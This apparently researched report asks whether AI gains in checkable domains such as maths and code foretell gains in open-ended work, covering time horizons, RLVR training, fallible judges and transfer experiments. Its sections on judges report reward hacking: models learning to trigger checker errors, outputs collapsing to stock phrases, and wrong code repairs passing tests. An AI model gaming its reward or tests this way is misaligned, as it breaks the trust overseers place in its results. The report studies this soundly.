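# Do measurable domains give early warning of AI capabilities in unmeasured ones?

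## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Researchers measure AI progress mostly in mathematics, programming and computer security, because in those fields a program can check whether an answer is right. There is no such check for much of the work that people most want forecasts about, such as running an organisation, advising a client or deciding what to investigate next. When AI models improve at work that a program can check, forecasters want to know whether similar improvement follows in other work, and how much later.

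Two events on 20 November 2026 show why the answer is not obvious. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026), Alpöge had worked with Claude and released a formal version of the proof in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. On the same day, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR had asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology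 Review.

The comparison is uncontrolled, because METR tested public models, while Alpöge is an expert who worked alongside Claude. But the pattern is common in reports on AI. It could have several causes, and what a forecaster can conclude from it depends heavily on which ones are responsible.

### A scale of measurability

A *measurable domain* is a field where people can score success easily, quickly and with little dispute, usually by running a program. An *open-ended domain* is one where success is poorly defined, takes a long time to observe or depends on expert judgment. Most work falls between these extremes.

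Formal proofs are at the measurable end. The *checker* (the program, test suite or proof assistant that marks an answer) accepts or rejects a proof in Lean, leaving mathematicians little to dispute except whether the formal statement matches the one they meant. Security challenges are also near this end, since the attacker in a typical exercise succeeds only by retrieving a hidden string of characters. Coding tests are a little less measurable. They give a verdict in seconds, but a test suite covers only what its writer thought of, so a program can pass and still be bad code.

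Legal drafting is well past the middle of the range from easy to hard to measure. A lawyer can spot a missing clause in an hour, but a contract's quality may become clear only in a dispute years later, and two good lawyers may disagree about it in the meantime. Management also takes a long time to judge, and luck, the market and other people's work all affect the result. Nobody can rerun the year under a different manager. Choosing a research direction is harder still to measure, because results may take a decade and there are none from the directions nobody pursued to compare them with.

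This scale applies to tasks rather than whole professions. The tasks in mathematics span nearly all of it. Machines can now produce proofs on demand, but Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, points out that mathematicians must still decide which questions matter without a "hard" technical signal. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, similarly quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston as saying that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would therefore be strong evidence of its ability to prove theorems but rather weak evidence of its ability to choose what to prove.

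METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures part of the scale by rating software and research tasks on 16 features that make real work "messy", such as a changing environment, a resource that runs out, or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than 8. The paper estimates that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Much professional work is thus about as messy as the benchmark's messiest tasks, or messier.

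The same paper also describes a test in which people, rather than a program, graded attempted fixes to a handful of real issues from METR's own code, as they would when reviewing a colleague's change. The code's maintainers took about 3.5 minutes per attempt, and their scores correlated at 88–91%. Outside contractors took 8 minutes, and their scores correlated at only 50–60%. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that even in programming, agreement depends heavily on who is judging when no program checks the work.

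### Three explanations

Abilities may only seem to arrive in measurable domains first. On the *general-ability* explanation, each new generation of models is better at nearly everything, but people notice the gains in mathematics and coding first because work there is easy to score and someone scores it on the day of release. Gains in legal advice or management go unrecorded until somebody pays experts to assess them. This explanation appeals to people who combine many tests into a single scale, as the research group Epoch AI does in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*.

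According to the *partial-transfer* explanation, models improve first on tasks where a checker can verify their answers, because developers train them on those tasks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model makes many attempts at a problem and receives a reward when a checker accepts one. Some of the ability it gains carries over to kinds of tasks it did not train on, which researchers call *transfer*. For example, a model that has learned to look for errors in its proofs may also look for errors in a contract.

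On the *domain-specific* explanation, little or nothing carries over. The model has learned to prove theorems and pass tests, but its judgment about research directions improves only if developers find a way to train that too, or if it improves for unrelated reasons.

The explanations make different predictions about order, correlation, and *lag*, the time between reaching a given level of ability in a measurable domain and reaching the comparable level in an open-ended one.

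| Explanation | Order | Lag | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Abilities rise together; only the reports arrive in sequence | Near zero, or constant where the open-ended task is simply harder | High, even among models released at the same time |
| Partial transfer | Measurable domains lead | Positive, and longer for tasks that share less with the training | Moderate, and weaker for more distant tasks |
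| Domain-specific gains | Measurable domains lead; open-ended ones may never follow | No stable value; the gap widens | Close to zero after allowing for release date |

The allowance for release date in the last column is needed because this year's models beat last year's at almost everything, so scores in any two fields will rise together over time. A chart of mathematics scores against legal scores from 2020 to 2026 would slope upwards under all three explanations. Comparing models of the same age is more informative, because it shows whether the better provers among them also give better legal advice. A training experiment, in which the experimenter adds checkable practice to one copy of a model, leaves another copy alone, and sees what else changes, is better still.

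The messiness ratings offer a first piece of evidence. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks than the length of the tasks would suggest, with success falling by roughly 8% for each additional messiness feature. But on tasks of under an hour, success rates had risen by 40 percentage points since January 2023 on both the messier and the cleaner tasks. General ability predicts this pattern of lower success with equal improvement. The pattern fits less well with the domain-specific account, on which the gap between the two groups should widen. This evidence is probably weak, because even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, so the comparison is between two groups of measurable tasks.

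The explanations also have different implications for forecasters. If general ability is the right account, a startling result in mathematics is a reason to test the same model on open-ended work now, since the ability may already be there. If transfer is partial, people would have some time to prepare. If gains are domain-specific, the result is evidence only about mathematics. The right account may also vary by task. For example, skill at keeping track of a long argument might transfer widely while taste in research problems does not.

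### Three tests of early warning

In this report, a measured result is an *early warning* of an unmeasured ability if it comes before the ability, predicts it better than chance and leaves time to act.

To give early warning, a measured result has to come before the unmeasured capability, by enough time to be useful. It is hard to tell when the unmeasured capability appeared. If experts first grade models' legal work in 2026 and find it good, the ability may be new that year, or a 2024 model that nobody examined may already have had it. Late grading makes the lead look longer than it was. This is one form of *measurability bias*, the distortion that arises because people test, train on and report what is easy to score.

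A forecaster who knows only that AI improves every year can predict that models will write better contracts in two years, and will usually be right. A measured result is therefore useful only if forecasts that use it have smaller errors than forecasts based on the date alone.

Forecasting AI capabilities from dates alone is a reasonable approach, but it leaves errors that better information might reduce. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that the best model would manage by the end of the year. The best model could then manage tasks of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra guessed 24 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By early March a new model, released two and a half months after the previous leader, was estimated to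 manage 12-hour tasks. At a doubling every seven months, a rise from five hours to 12 should have taken almost nine months. The size of the miss is unclear because the estimate was very uncertain (its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours).

A useful indicator gives **few false alarms**. One that goes off at every advance will precede every later ability, but it is useless as a warning. Chess is the standard example. Epoch AI reports a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that researchers in the early 1990s, had they judged computers by chess, would have credited them with tasks that take a person hours or days. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, but even with a large error in it, chess would still have given a false alarm, since those computers could do almost no other intellectual work. To count false alarms, a forecaster has to say in advance what should follow and by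 when, because without a deadline any failed alarm can be described as one that has not come true yet.

### The time horizon

To say that one field lags another, we need a way to compare levels of ability across the two. The most widely used unit is human working time. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time skilled people take to do the task. Percentage scores are unsuitable for this comparison because 60% on a hard test may show more ability than 90% on an easy one.

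METR obtains it by timing people. For most tasks in the original study, experienced professionals made attempts against the clock, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times; where they had no usable attempt, they estimated. They then ran each model about eight times on each task, recorded successes and failures, and fitted a curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log2(h/t)))

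Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues don't specify the base of the logarithm. We use base 2, following *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), so each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by β. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the formula gives 50%.

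A model with a 50% horizon of 2 hours and β = 0.6 has about a 23% chance of completing an 8-hour task. The ratio h/t is 1/4, its base-2 logarithm is −2, and multiplying by 0.6 gives −1.2. The probability is therefore 1/(1 + exp(1.2)), or about 1/4.32. The same model succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 24 minutes or less, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found roughly the same ratio in their data.

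That 23% is an average over many 8-hour tasks and would be a poor guess for any single one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't measure how long a model works, since AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do.

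The *doubling time* is the number of months the best models' horizon takes to double. Kwa and colleagues estimate it at 212 days, about seven months, for 2019 to early 2025, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. If two horizons grow at the same steady rate, the lag between them is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% reliability and about 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio is about four, or two doublings, so on this trend the best models would reach 59 minutes at 80% reliability about 14 months after reaching it at 50%.

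The ratios between fields can be much larger. METR (2026) describes horizons in different domains as differing by orders of magnitude. A hundredfold gap would be a lag of almost four years at a seven-month doubling time, and a little over two years at four months. These figures hold only if horizons in both domains grow at the same rate. METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, but Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmark horizons and those on real work inside AI companies is growing. If he is right, there is no fixed lag to calculate.

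Growth rates can also be estimated more reliably than levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong. An error of that size in one field but not the other would shift an estimated lag by about eight months.

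Equal ratios of task length may not mean equal progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to 228 METR tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that the relationship between length and difficulty is regular for tasks longer than those in the set. METR also calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task suite it was using in May 2026.

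The formula lacks some of its inputs for more open-ended tasks. METR notes that most jobs involve measures of success that no algorithm can score. Choosing a research direction, for example, has no agreed human time to use as *t*, and no one can record a success or failure on the day the choice is made.

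## Why progress may come sooner, or be seen sooner, where answers can be checked

If nobody can promptly tell whether a model's work succeeded, developers have no reward to train it with and evaluators have no score to report. Lacking a reward would delay the ability itself, as in the partial-transfer and domain-specific explanations, while lacking a score would delay only its discovery, as in the general-ability explanation, and both delays can happen at once.

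### How a checker trains a model

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, trace the name RLVR to the training recipe for Tülu 3, an open language model. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then made the method popular. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, which differ because it picks its words partly at random.
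2. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training program calculates how far each reward lies above or below the group's average. This figure is the attempt's *advantage*.
4. The program adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

The checker can be very simple. The mathematics grader in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) takes the final answer, which the model must put in a box, and compares it with the known answer, using an algebra program to interpret formulas.

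In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the standard method for this kind of training, the advantage of attempt *i* is

A_i = (r_i − m) / s

where r_i is its reward, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that two of eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. A success counts three times as much as a failure because successes were three times rarer. The program applies an attempt's advantage to every word in it, so a solution that took a wrong turn and recovered earns credit for the wrong turn too.

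*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the size of the adjustment scales with that same standard deviation. It is largest when half the attempts succeed, and zero when all succeed or all fail. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two times in three (0.95^8 = 0.66), and so learn nothing from the problem. Using recorded success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that a model would learn nothing from 44% of groups of eight attempts.

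A checker therefore doesn't help on problems that the model never solves. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from a mathematical model of training, in which RLVR strengthens ways of reasoning that an AI model already uses occasionally but can't create new ones. Developers can partly get around this by starting with easier problems, if skill at those carries over to harder ones.

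### When the reward comes from a fallible judge

To train a model on legal advice, developers could replace the checker with a judge, usually another AI model. Rad and colleagues describe the quality of a judge by a single number:

J = (share of good answers it approves) − (share of bad answers it approves)

A perfect checker has J = 1, and a judge that tosses a coin has J = 0. A judge that is right 80% of the time about both good and bad answers has J = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In the group of eight above, this judge would on average approve 1.6 of the two correct attempts and 1.2 of the six wrong ones, so over 40% of the rewards would go to wrong answers. The model would still learn, because a correct attempt is four times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, a lower J slows learning but doesn't change the final result, as long as J stays above zero. Below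 zero, training makes the model worse. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python while deliberately corrupting its rewards, and it improved when J was above zero and got worse when J was below zero, as predicted.

This result assumes that the judge's errors are random. Gupta and Joshi find that models often tolerate random errors well. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, one model's accuracy on a mathematics test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% under correct rewards. A different model collapsed when 30% were reversed. Errors with a pattern can do far more damage, because the model can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues,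 an AI judge tended to wrongly reward phrases that sound like the start of careful reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns the reward without doing the task. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of training methods, reward hacking is why DeepSeek's developers avoided AI judges when they trained DeepSeek-R1 to reason. They used only rule-based rewards at that stage, then added a model of human preferences in a later stage to make the answers more helpful. So in at least one influential case, developers trained on checkable tasks first, as the partial-transfer explanation assumes.

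Judges also have to be quite accurate before they help. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the model worse, while those at 92% or more improved it. According to the formula, a model trained with a judge that is right 80% of the time should still improve, but slowly. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that real judges' errors are not random.

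Even an accurate judge may apply the wrong criteria. When developers train a model on medical advice, they typically give the judge a *rubric*, a list of points that a good answer should cover. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a weak judge increasingly gave credit for points the answers did not cover. A strong judge didn't have this problem, but other judges who compared the answers without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of questions. The model had learned to satisfy a rubric that left out much of what makes an answer good.

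Checkers in measurable domains have faults too. Mathematics graders almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7–14% of correct ones, often over formatting. Tests of code tend to accept wrong answers instead. An automated attacker found repairs that were known to be wrong but still passed for 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. *Veritas* (2026) recounts that 93 developers had already screened 1,699 candidate tasks for this benchmark and discarded 68% of them, after flagging 61% for tests that might reject valid solutions.

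The two kinds of domain therefore differ only in degree, though the difference is large. Once someone repairs a test, it can mark millions of attempts correctly with almost no further effort, whereas a better human judge still has to read every answer. How far these findings apply to the largest models is uncertain. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

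### Does ease of checking govern the pace of learning?

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turns this mechanism into a general claim. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is verifiable to the extent that:

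- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- a check takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution
- solutions can be ranked, and not only passed or failed.

A Sudoku puzzle meets the criteria on this list well because the grid is slow to fill in but quick to check. A new diet meets them poorly, since anyone can propose one in a sentence but finding out whether it works takes years.

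Wei gives two reasons to believe the law. The first is that a fast, accurate checker allows many adjustments during training, each with a strong signal. The second is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify, and models have solved most of them. The second reason is weak. Wei also observes that virtually every popular benchmark of the past decade has the first four properties, and that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. This leaves hardly any record of progress on hard-to-verify tasks to compare the successes with.

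The law is also little help in predicting when a task will be solved. Proof assistants are decades old, so a computer could have checked a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis long before Alpöge produced one with Claude in November 2026. The proof had to wait until models, and the mathematicians working with them, were able to find it. This fits how RLVR works, since a model learns nothing from a checker until some of its attempts succeed. Ease of checking seems to multiply an ability that already exists, so two equally checkable tasks can be solved many years apart.

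*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tests this more directly by comparing how well language models solve problems with how well they judge proposed solutions. Relative to their skill at solving, models were better judges on competition mathematics, school arithmetic, logic puzzles and Sudoku than on other tasks, and using a model as a judge raised accuracy more. Checking helped less on tasks such as recalling facts, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. This supports Wei's claim that the gap between solving and checking matters, but the experiment measured the benefit of checking answers, not the speed of training. Models also judged best on the tasks they solved best, so some tasks may look easy to verify simply because models are already good at them.

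Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, agree that AI-assisted discovery has advanced fastest where checking is easy and automatic. They distinguish two kinds of task that are hard to check. For a new drug, the standard of success is clear, but the result takes years and costs a great deal. For a new concept, such as entropy when physicists first proposed it, there may be no standard yet, because much of its value lies in questions that nobody could ask before the concept existed. Faster laboratories or better simulations could make it practical to train AI on tasks like drug discovery, but it is harder to see what would do the same for developing new concepts.

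The volume of research also gives some indirect evidence. If AI helps most where people can check its output, mathematicians should have gained more from it than other scientists. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) counted papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post their work before publication. Listings in mathematics rose by 33.5% between the first eight months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, while those in physics rose by 16.5%. To allow for growth across the whole server, the study also compared mathematics with a weighted combination of other fields that had tracked it closely up to 2025, and mathematics ended up 11.9% higher. The timing fits Wei's claim, but the number of papers is a poor measure of ability. Mathematicians may be splitting their work more finely or writing it up faster, and most of these papers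 contain no proof that a computer has checked.

### Where researchers have built self-improvement loops

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, tested a version of the claim across fields by counting self-improvement loops. In such a loop, an AI system examines the record of its attempts, changes its training data, supporting software or internal parameters, and starts again from the changed version. They drew candidates from three surveys and three community lists, covering papers from 2022 to August 2026. Forty-five systems had completed a loop and had a reported numerical result on a named benchmark. Some worked in more than one field, which gave 55 loops across 22 domains.

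They then placed each domain on a five-level scale, based on how people verify work on the benchmark closest to the field's actual practice.

| Rung | Method of verification | Domains | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running tests or matching an exact answer | 9 | 41 |
| 2 | Simulation | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | Reproducing a reported result | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Carrying out a procedure with an instrument | 3 | 1 |
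| 5 | Expert judgment against a rubric | 6 | 1 |

Domains on higher-numbered rungs tended to have fewer loops (rank correlation −0.75). The only loop on the fifth rung was in law, for the narrow task of sorting cases by criminal charge, which has exact answers. Eight domains, including economics, history and clinical medicine, had no loops.

Tan and colleagues tested whether researchers had simply built loops where models were already capable, using the 17 domains for which they had a capability score. The correlation between rung and loops was still −0.67 after controlling for capability. The correlation between capability and loops fell from 0.64 to 0.45 after controlling for rung, and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that verification, not capability, limits self-improvement.

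That conclusion is too strong for 17 data points. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the effect of verification runs from 0.26 to 0.87 in size, and the interval for capability runs from −0.06 to 0.77. The intervals overlap so much that capability could matter just as much as verification. The scores are also hard to compare. The software and mathematics scores come from 2026 models, while four of the five scores on the fifth rung come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answering multiple-choice questions. Newer models would probably score higher, but a test of real practice would probably give lower scores, so those four scores could be too high or too low.

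The selection method is a bigger problem. A loop was counted only if it had a result on a named benchmark, which favours fields where benchmarks are easy to make. Tan and colleagues also added four domains in the latest update because new systems had appeared in them, and all four are on the bottom two rungs. These additions did not create the correlation, which was about as strong before the update (−0.79 across 18 domains), but the benchmark rule applied throughout.

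The count's main limitation is that it shows where researchers have put their effort, not how fast abilities grew there. It is good evidence that people build training loops where answers are easy to check. That is one step in Wei's argument and a reason to expect measurable domains to lead, but the count doesn't measure how far they lead.

A task's place on the ladder can also change. Wei points out that work done in advance can make a task easier to check. With an answer key, for example, anyone can mark a hard mathematics problem. AI may now do some of that work. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a checker for AI systems that carry out tasks on websites. An AI research agent, starting from scratch, built a version that reached about 70% of the quality of a human expert's in 5% of the time. Such checkers are harder to build where the rules are unwritten.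 *Veritas* gives the example of an AI agent handling refunds. Company policy may require the agent to ask for confirmation before paying and to file a report afterwards, but neither requirement appears in the customer's request.

If AI makes checkers much easier to build, some open-ended work will become measurable, and a lag estimated from past data will be too long for that work.

### How long a gain can go unnoticed

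A simple example gives a sense of how long the delay in noticing a gain could be. Suppose that models succeed at 50% of tasks in two fields, and that the true rate rises by 10 percentage points every six months in both. Evaluators test a model at the start and test newer ones later, each time on *n* fresh tasks. They announce progress once the measured gain exceeds two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. The standard error of the gain is

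SE = √[(p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)) / n]

where p0 and p1 are the measured success rates in the first and later tests.

With 1,000 automatically scored tasks, two standard errors are about 4.5 points, and the true rate rises by that much in just under 3 months. With 50 tasks and a perfect judge, the gain has to reach about 19 points, which takes 12 months. If the judge is right only 80% of the time, J shrinks the measured gain just as it weakens the training signal. The measured rate is 0.2 + 0.6p, so a true gain of 10 points is measured as 6, and evaluators have to wait about 19 months to detect a gain.

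| Test | Measured gain per month | Months until the expected gain reaches the threshold | Months until an 80% chance of passing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks, automatic scoring | 1.7 points | 3 | 4 |
| 50 tasks, perfect judge | 1.7 points | 12 | 16 |
| 50 tasks, judge right 80% of the time | 1.0 point | 19 | 26 |

The last column is there because, when the expected gain equals the threshold, the gain measured in a real test has only about an even chance of passing it.

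In this example, progress in the open-ended field is detected about 16 months later than progress in the measurable one, although the abilities improved together. At the seven-month doubling time that METR estimated for software tasks, 16 months is more than two doublings. A forecaster who mistook the delay in detection for a real lag would estimate models' time horizon in the open-ended field at about a fifth of its true length.

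Evaluators can shorten the delay by giving every model the same tasks, so that differences in difficulty between two sets of tasks no longer add noise. Using more tasks also helps, but the 80% judge would need about 146 to match a perfect judge with 50, and experts have to read every answer. The delay can grow if the panel of judges meets only once a year, because a gain that would have been visible after 19 months then goes unreported until month 24.

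The calculation assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error throughout, which may not be true. Better models write more persuasive wrong answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an AI judge working without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. If the true success rate had stayed at 50%, that change alone would have raised the measured rate by about 25 percentage points. Judged tests can therefore show progress where there was none, as well as miss real progress.

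### Which tasks become benchmarks

Evaluators also choose what to test. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual reasoning benchmark as a set of plain-text questions that are easy to grade, that experts can answer within hours, and that experts answer better than AI does. Models have now largely mastered benchmarks built this way. Epoch AI suggests giving up at least one of these features, such as easy grading, but this makes a benchmark slower and more expensive to produce. It also notes that everyone in the field knows most real work has no short right answer, yet evaluators have been slow to test such work.

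One cheaper option is to use existing judges. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. Epoch AI proposes trying the same with law reviews, short-story competitions and prizes for conference papers. Those institutions have spent decades learning how to judge, but they give only a few verdicts a year, so samples would still be small.

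Designers also have a reason to choose tasks on which they expect progress soon. A benchmark on which every model scores zero for five years can't rank the models, and few people will use it. Choosing tasks this way makes fast progress more visible. Under the time-horizon formula with β = 0.6, each doubling of the horizon raises the log-odds of success by 0.6. On a test where models score 50%, one doubling lifts the score to about 65%. On a test where they score 1%, the same doubling lifts it to 1.8%, which would look like no progress. If designers put their mathematics tests near 50% and their management tests near 1%, a chart would show mathematics improving much faster even if the two improved at the same rate.

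When an open-ended field has a benchmark, the benchmark often covers only the part that is easy to mark. The capability scores for economics, history, philosophy and medicine in Tan and colleagues' audit all come from multiple-choice exams. In medicine, the best published score was 97% on such an exam, but 62% on a simulated consultation that judges marked against a rubric. The second score came from a much older model, so the true gap is probably smaller. Still, someone who saw only the exam score would think models had almost no room to improve in medicine.

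### Can mathematics and code stand in for other work?

Tests of open-ended work are expensive, so it would be convenient if well-chosen mathematics and coding tasks could replace them. *Mathematics and Coding are Universal AI Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) offers a proof that in one sense they can.

In the argument, a benchmark is a rule that gives every possible output a score between 0 and 1, and a model is a set of probabilities over outputs. Two benchmarks are close if every model in some chosen group gets nearly the same average score on both. By the theorem, for any benchmark and any margin of error above zero, some combination of mathematics and coding tasks comes within that margin of the benchmark. The theorem assumes that the models nearly always produce outputs from a single finite set, which a limit on length guarantees, and that small changes in the scores for individual tasks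 have only small effects on the overall result.

The proof rests on an unusual kind of coding task. For each possible output *w*, Chojecki defines the task "Submit source code that exactly matches the string", with *w* as the string. The score is 1 for *w* and 0 for anything else. Adding up these tasks with suitable weights reproduces any scoring rule:

score(x) = Σ f(w) · [x = w]

Here *f(w)* is the original benchmark's score for *w*, and the bracket is 1 when *x* is identical to *w* and 0 otherwise. Outputs outside the finite set are too rare to move the average by more than the permitted margin. Mathematics alone would not be enough, because a proof checker gives zero to everything that is not a proof and so can't separate good legal advice from bad.

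The proof is valid, but it doesn't reduce the work of evaluation. To build the substitute for a test of legal advice, someone would need *f(w)* for every possible piece of advice, so experts would have to grade them all beforehand, and the weights would contain the experts' judgments. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 answers of just 20 words.

The existence of a substitute also doesn't imply that skill transfers. In the proof, the model still has to answer the legal question, and only the scoring method counts as "coding". Two models could do equally well on ordinary programming tests even if one gives excellent legal advice and the other gives terrible advice. The theorem is consistent with this case, because the substitute contains legal grades that distinguish the two models. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the domain-specific explanation, on which programming scores provide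 no information about legal skill.

Chojecki suggests that compact sets of coding tasks could eventually replace much of the broader training data that developers use. For that to work, training on ordinary programming would have to make a model better at other things. The theorem compares scoring rules for models as they are and doesn't describe how training changes them, so testing this requires training experiments.

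## Experiments that train on checkable tasks and test on others

A training experiment can show whether practice on checkable tasks causes improvement elsewhere, because the trained and untrained copies of the model have the same size and the same earlier training. This also makes these experiments weak evidence about the general-ability explanation, according to which larger models and better data may improve everything at once. They are more direct evidence about whether gains from RLVR carry over to other fields or stay in the one where the model practised.

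Most of the experiments have two weaknesses. The models are small, usually with 1.5 to 35 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and many of the "other" tests have answer keys too.

### From mathematics to other questions with answer keys

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. A base model has learned mainly to continue text and has little practice answering requests. They trained one copy by RLVR, rewarding each correct final answer. They trained another by *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. They generated these solutions with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only those with correct answers.

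They then gave each model three groups of four tests. "Other reasoning" covers science, programming, planning and medical questions. "Non-reasoning" covers answering questions about a passage, using common sense, following instructions and spotting invented facts.

| Average score (%) | Base model | After RLVR | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
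| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for the RLVR model's other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

Training on mathematics alone therefore improved other abilities, at least under RLVR, but a few tests account for much of the gain. The planning score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement in other reasoning. Among the non-reasoning tests, the score on questions about a passage rose from 10% to 28.2%, while the score for following instructions rose by less than a point. A model that answers only 10% of questions correctly when given the passage is probably failing to answer in the expected form, so some of the improvement may come from learning to answer in that form.

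This also affects the paper's summary statistic, the *transferability index*, which is the average proportional gain in other tests divided by the average proportional gain in mathematics, multiplied by 100. The RLVR model's index for non-reasoning tasks is 29. Proportional gains are largest where the starting score is lowest, and without the passage questions the index would be about 5.

The contrast between RLVR and SFT also appeared in the same paper's survey of more than 20 public models. A likely reason is that RLVR reinforces some of a model's own attempts, while SFT trains it to imitate another model's writing. When asked for a resignation email, the RLVR model made 14 word choices that the base model would have ranked differently. The SFT model made 158, many of them words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which suit working through a maths problem better than writing an email.

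Part of the contrast, however, comes from stopping SFT too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned the same base model on 20,480 mathematics solutions. They found the same weak transfer after one pass through the data, but after eight passes the score for programming had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%, for graduate-level science from 44.1% to 63.3%, and for following instructions from 64.2% to 68.9%. Many scores fell before they rose. Training on poorer solutions cut the programming score to 20.4%. The model also became more willing to answer harmful requests.

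Transfer may depend more on whose solutions the model copies than on which training method the developer uses. In *ROSS* (2026), supervised training on a 35-billion-parameter model's own successful mathematics attempts improved its programming and instruction following. But *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that models given supervised fine-tuning on mathematics failed at programming problems, and vice versa.

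### Which fields benefit

Mathematics and programming may be unusually easy to improve by training on other fields. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, 2025) built sets of checkable problems in six fields: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) and tables. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one field at a time. They did not include a comparison group trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

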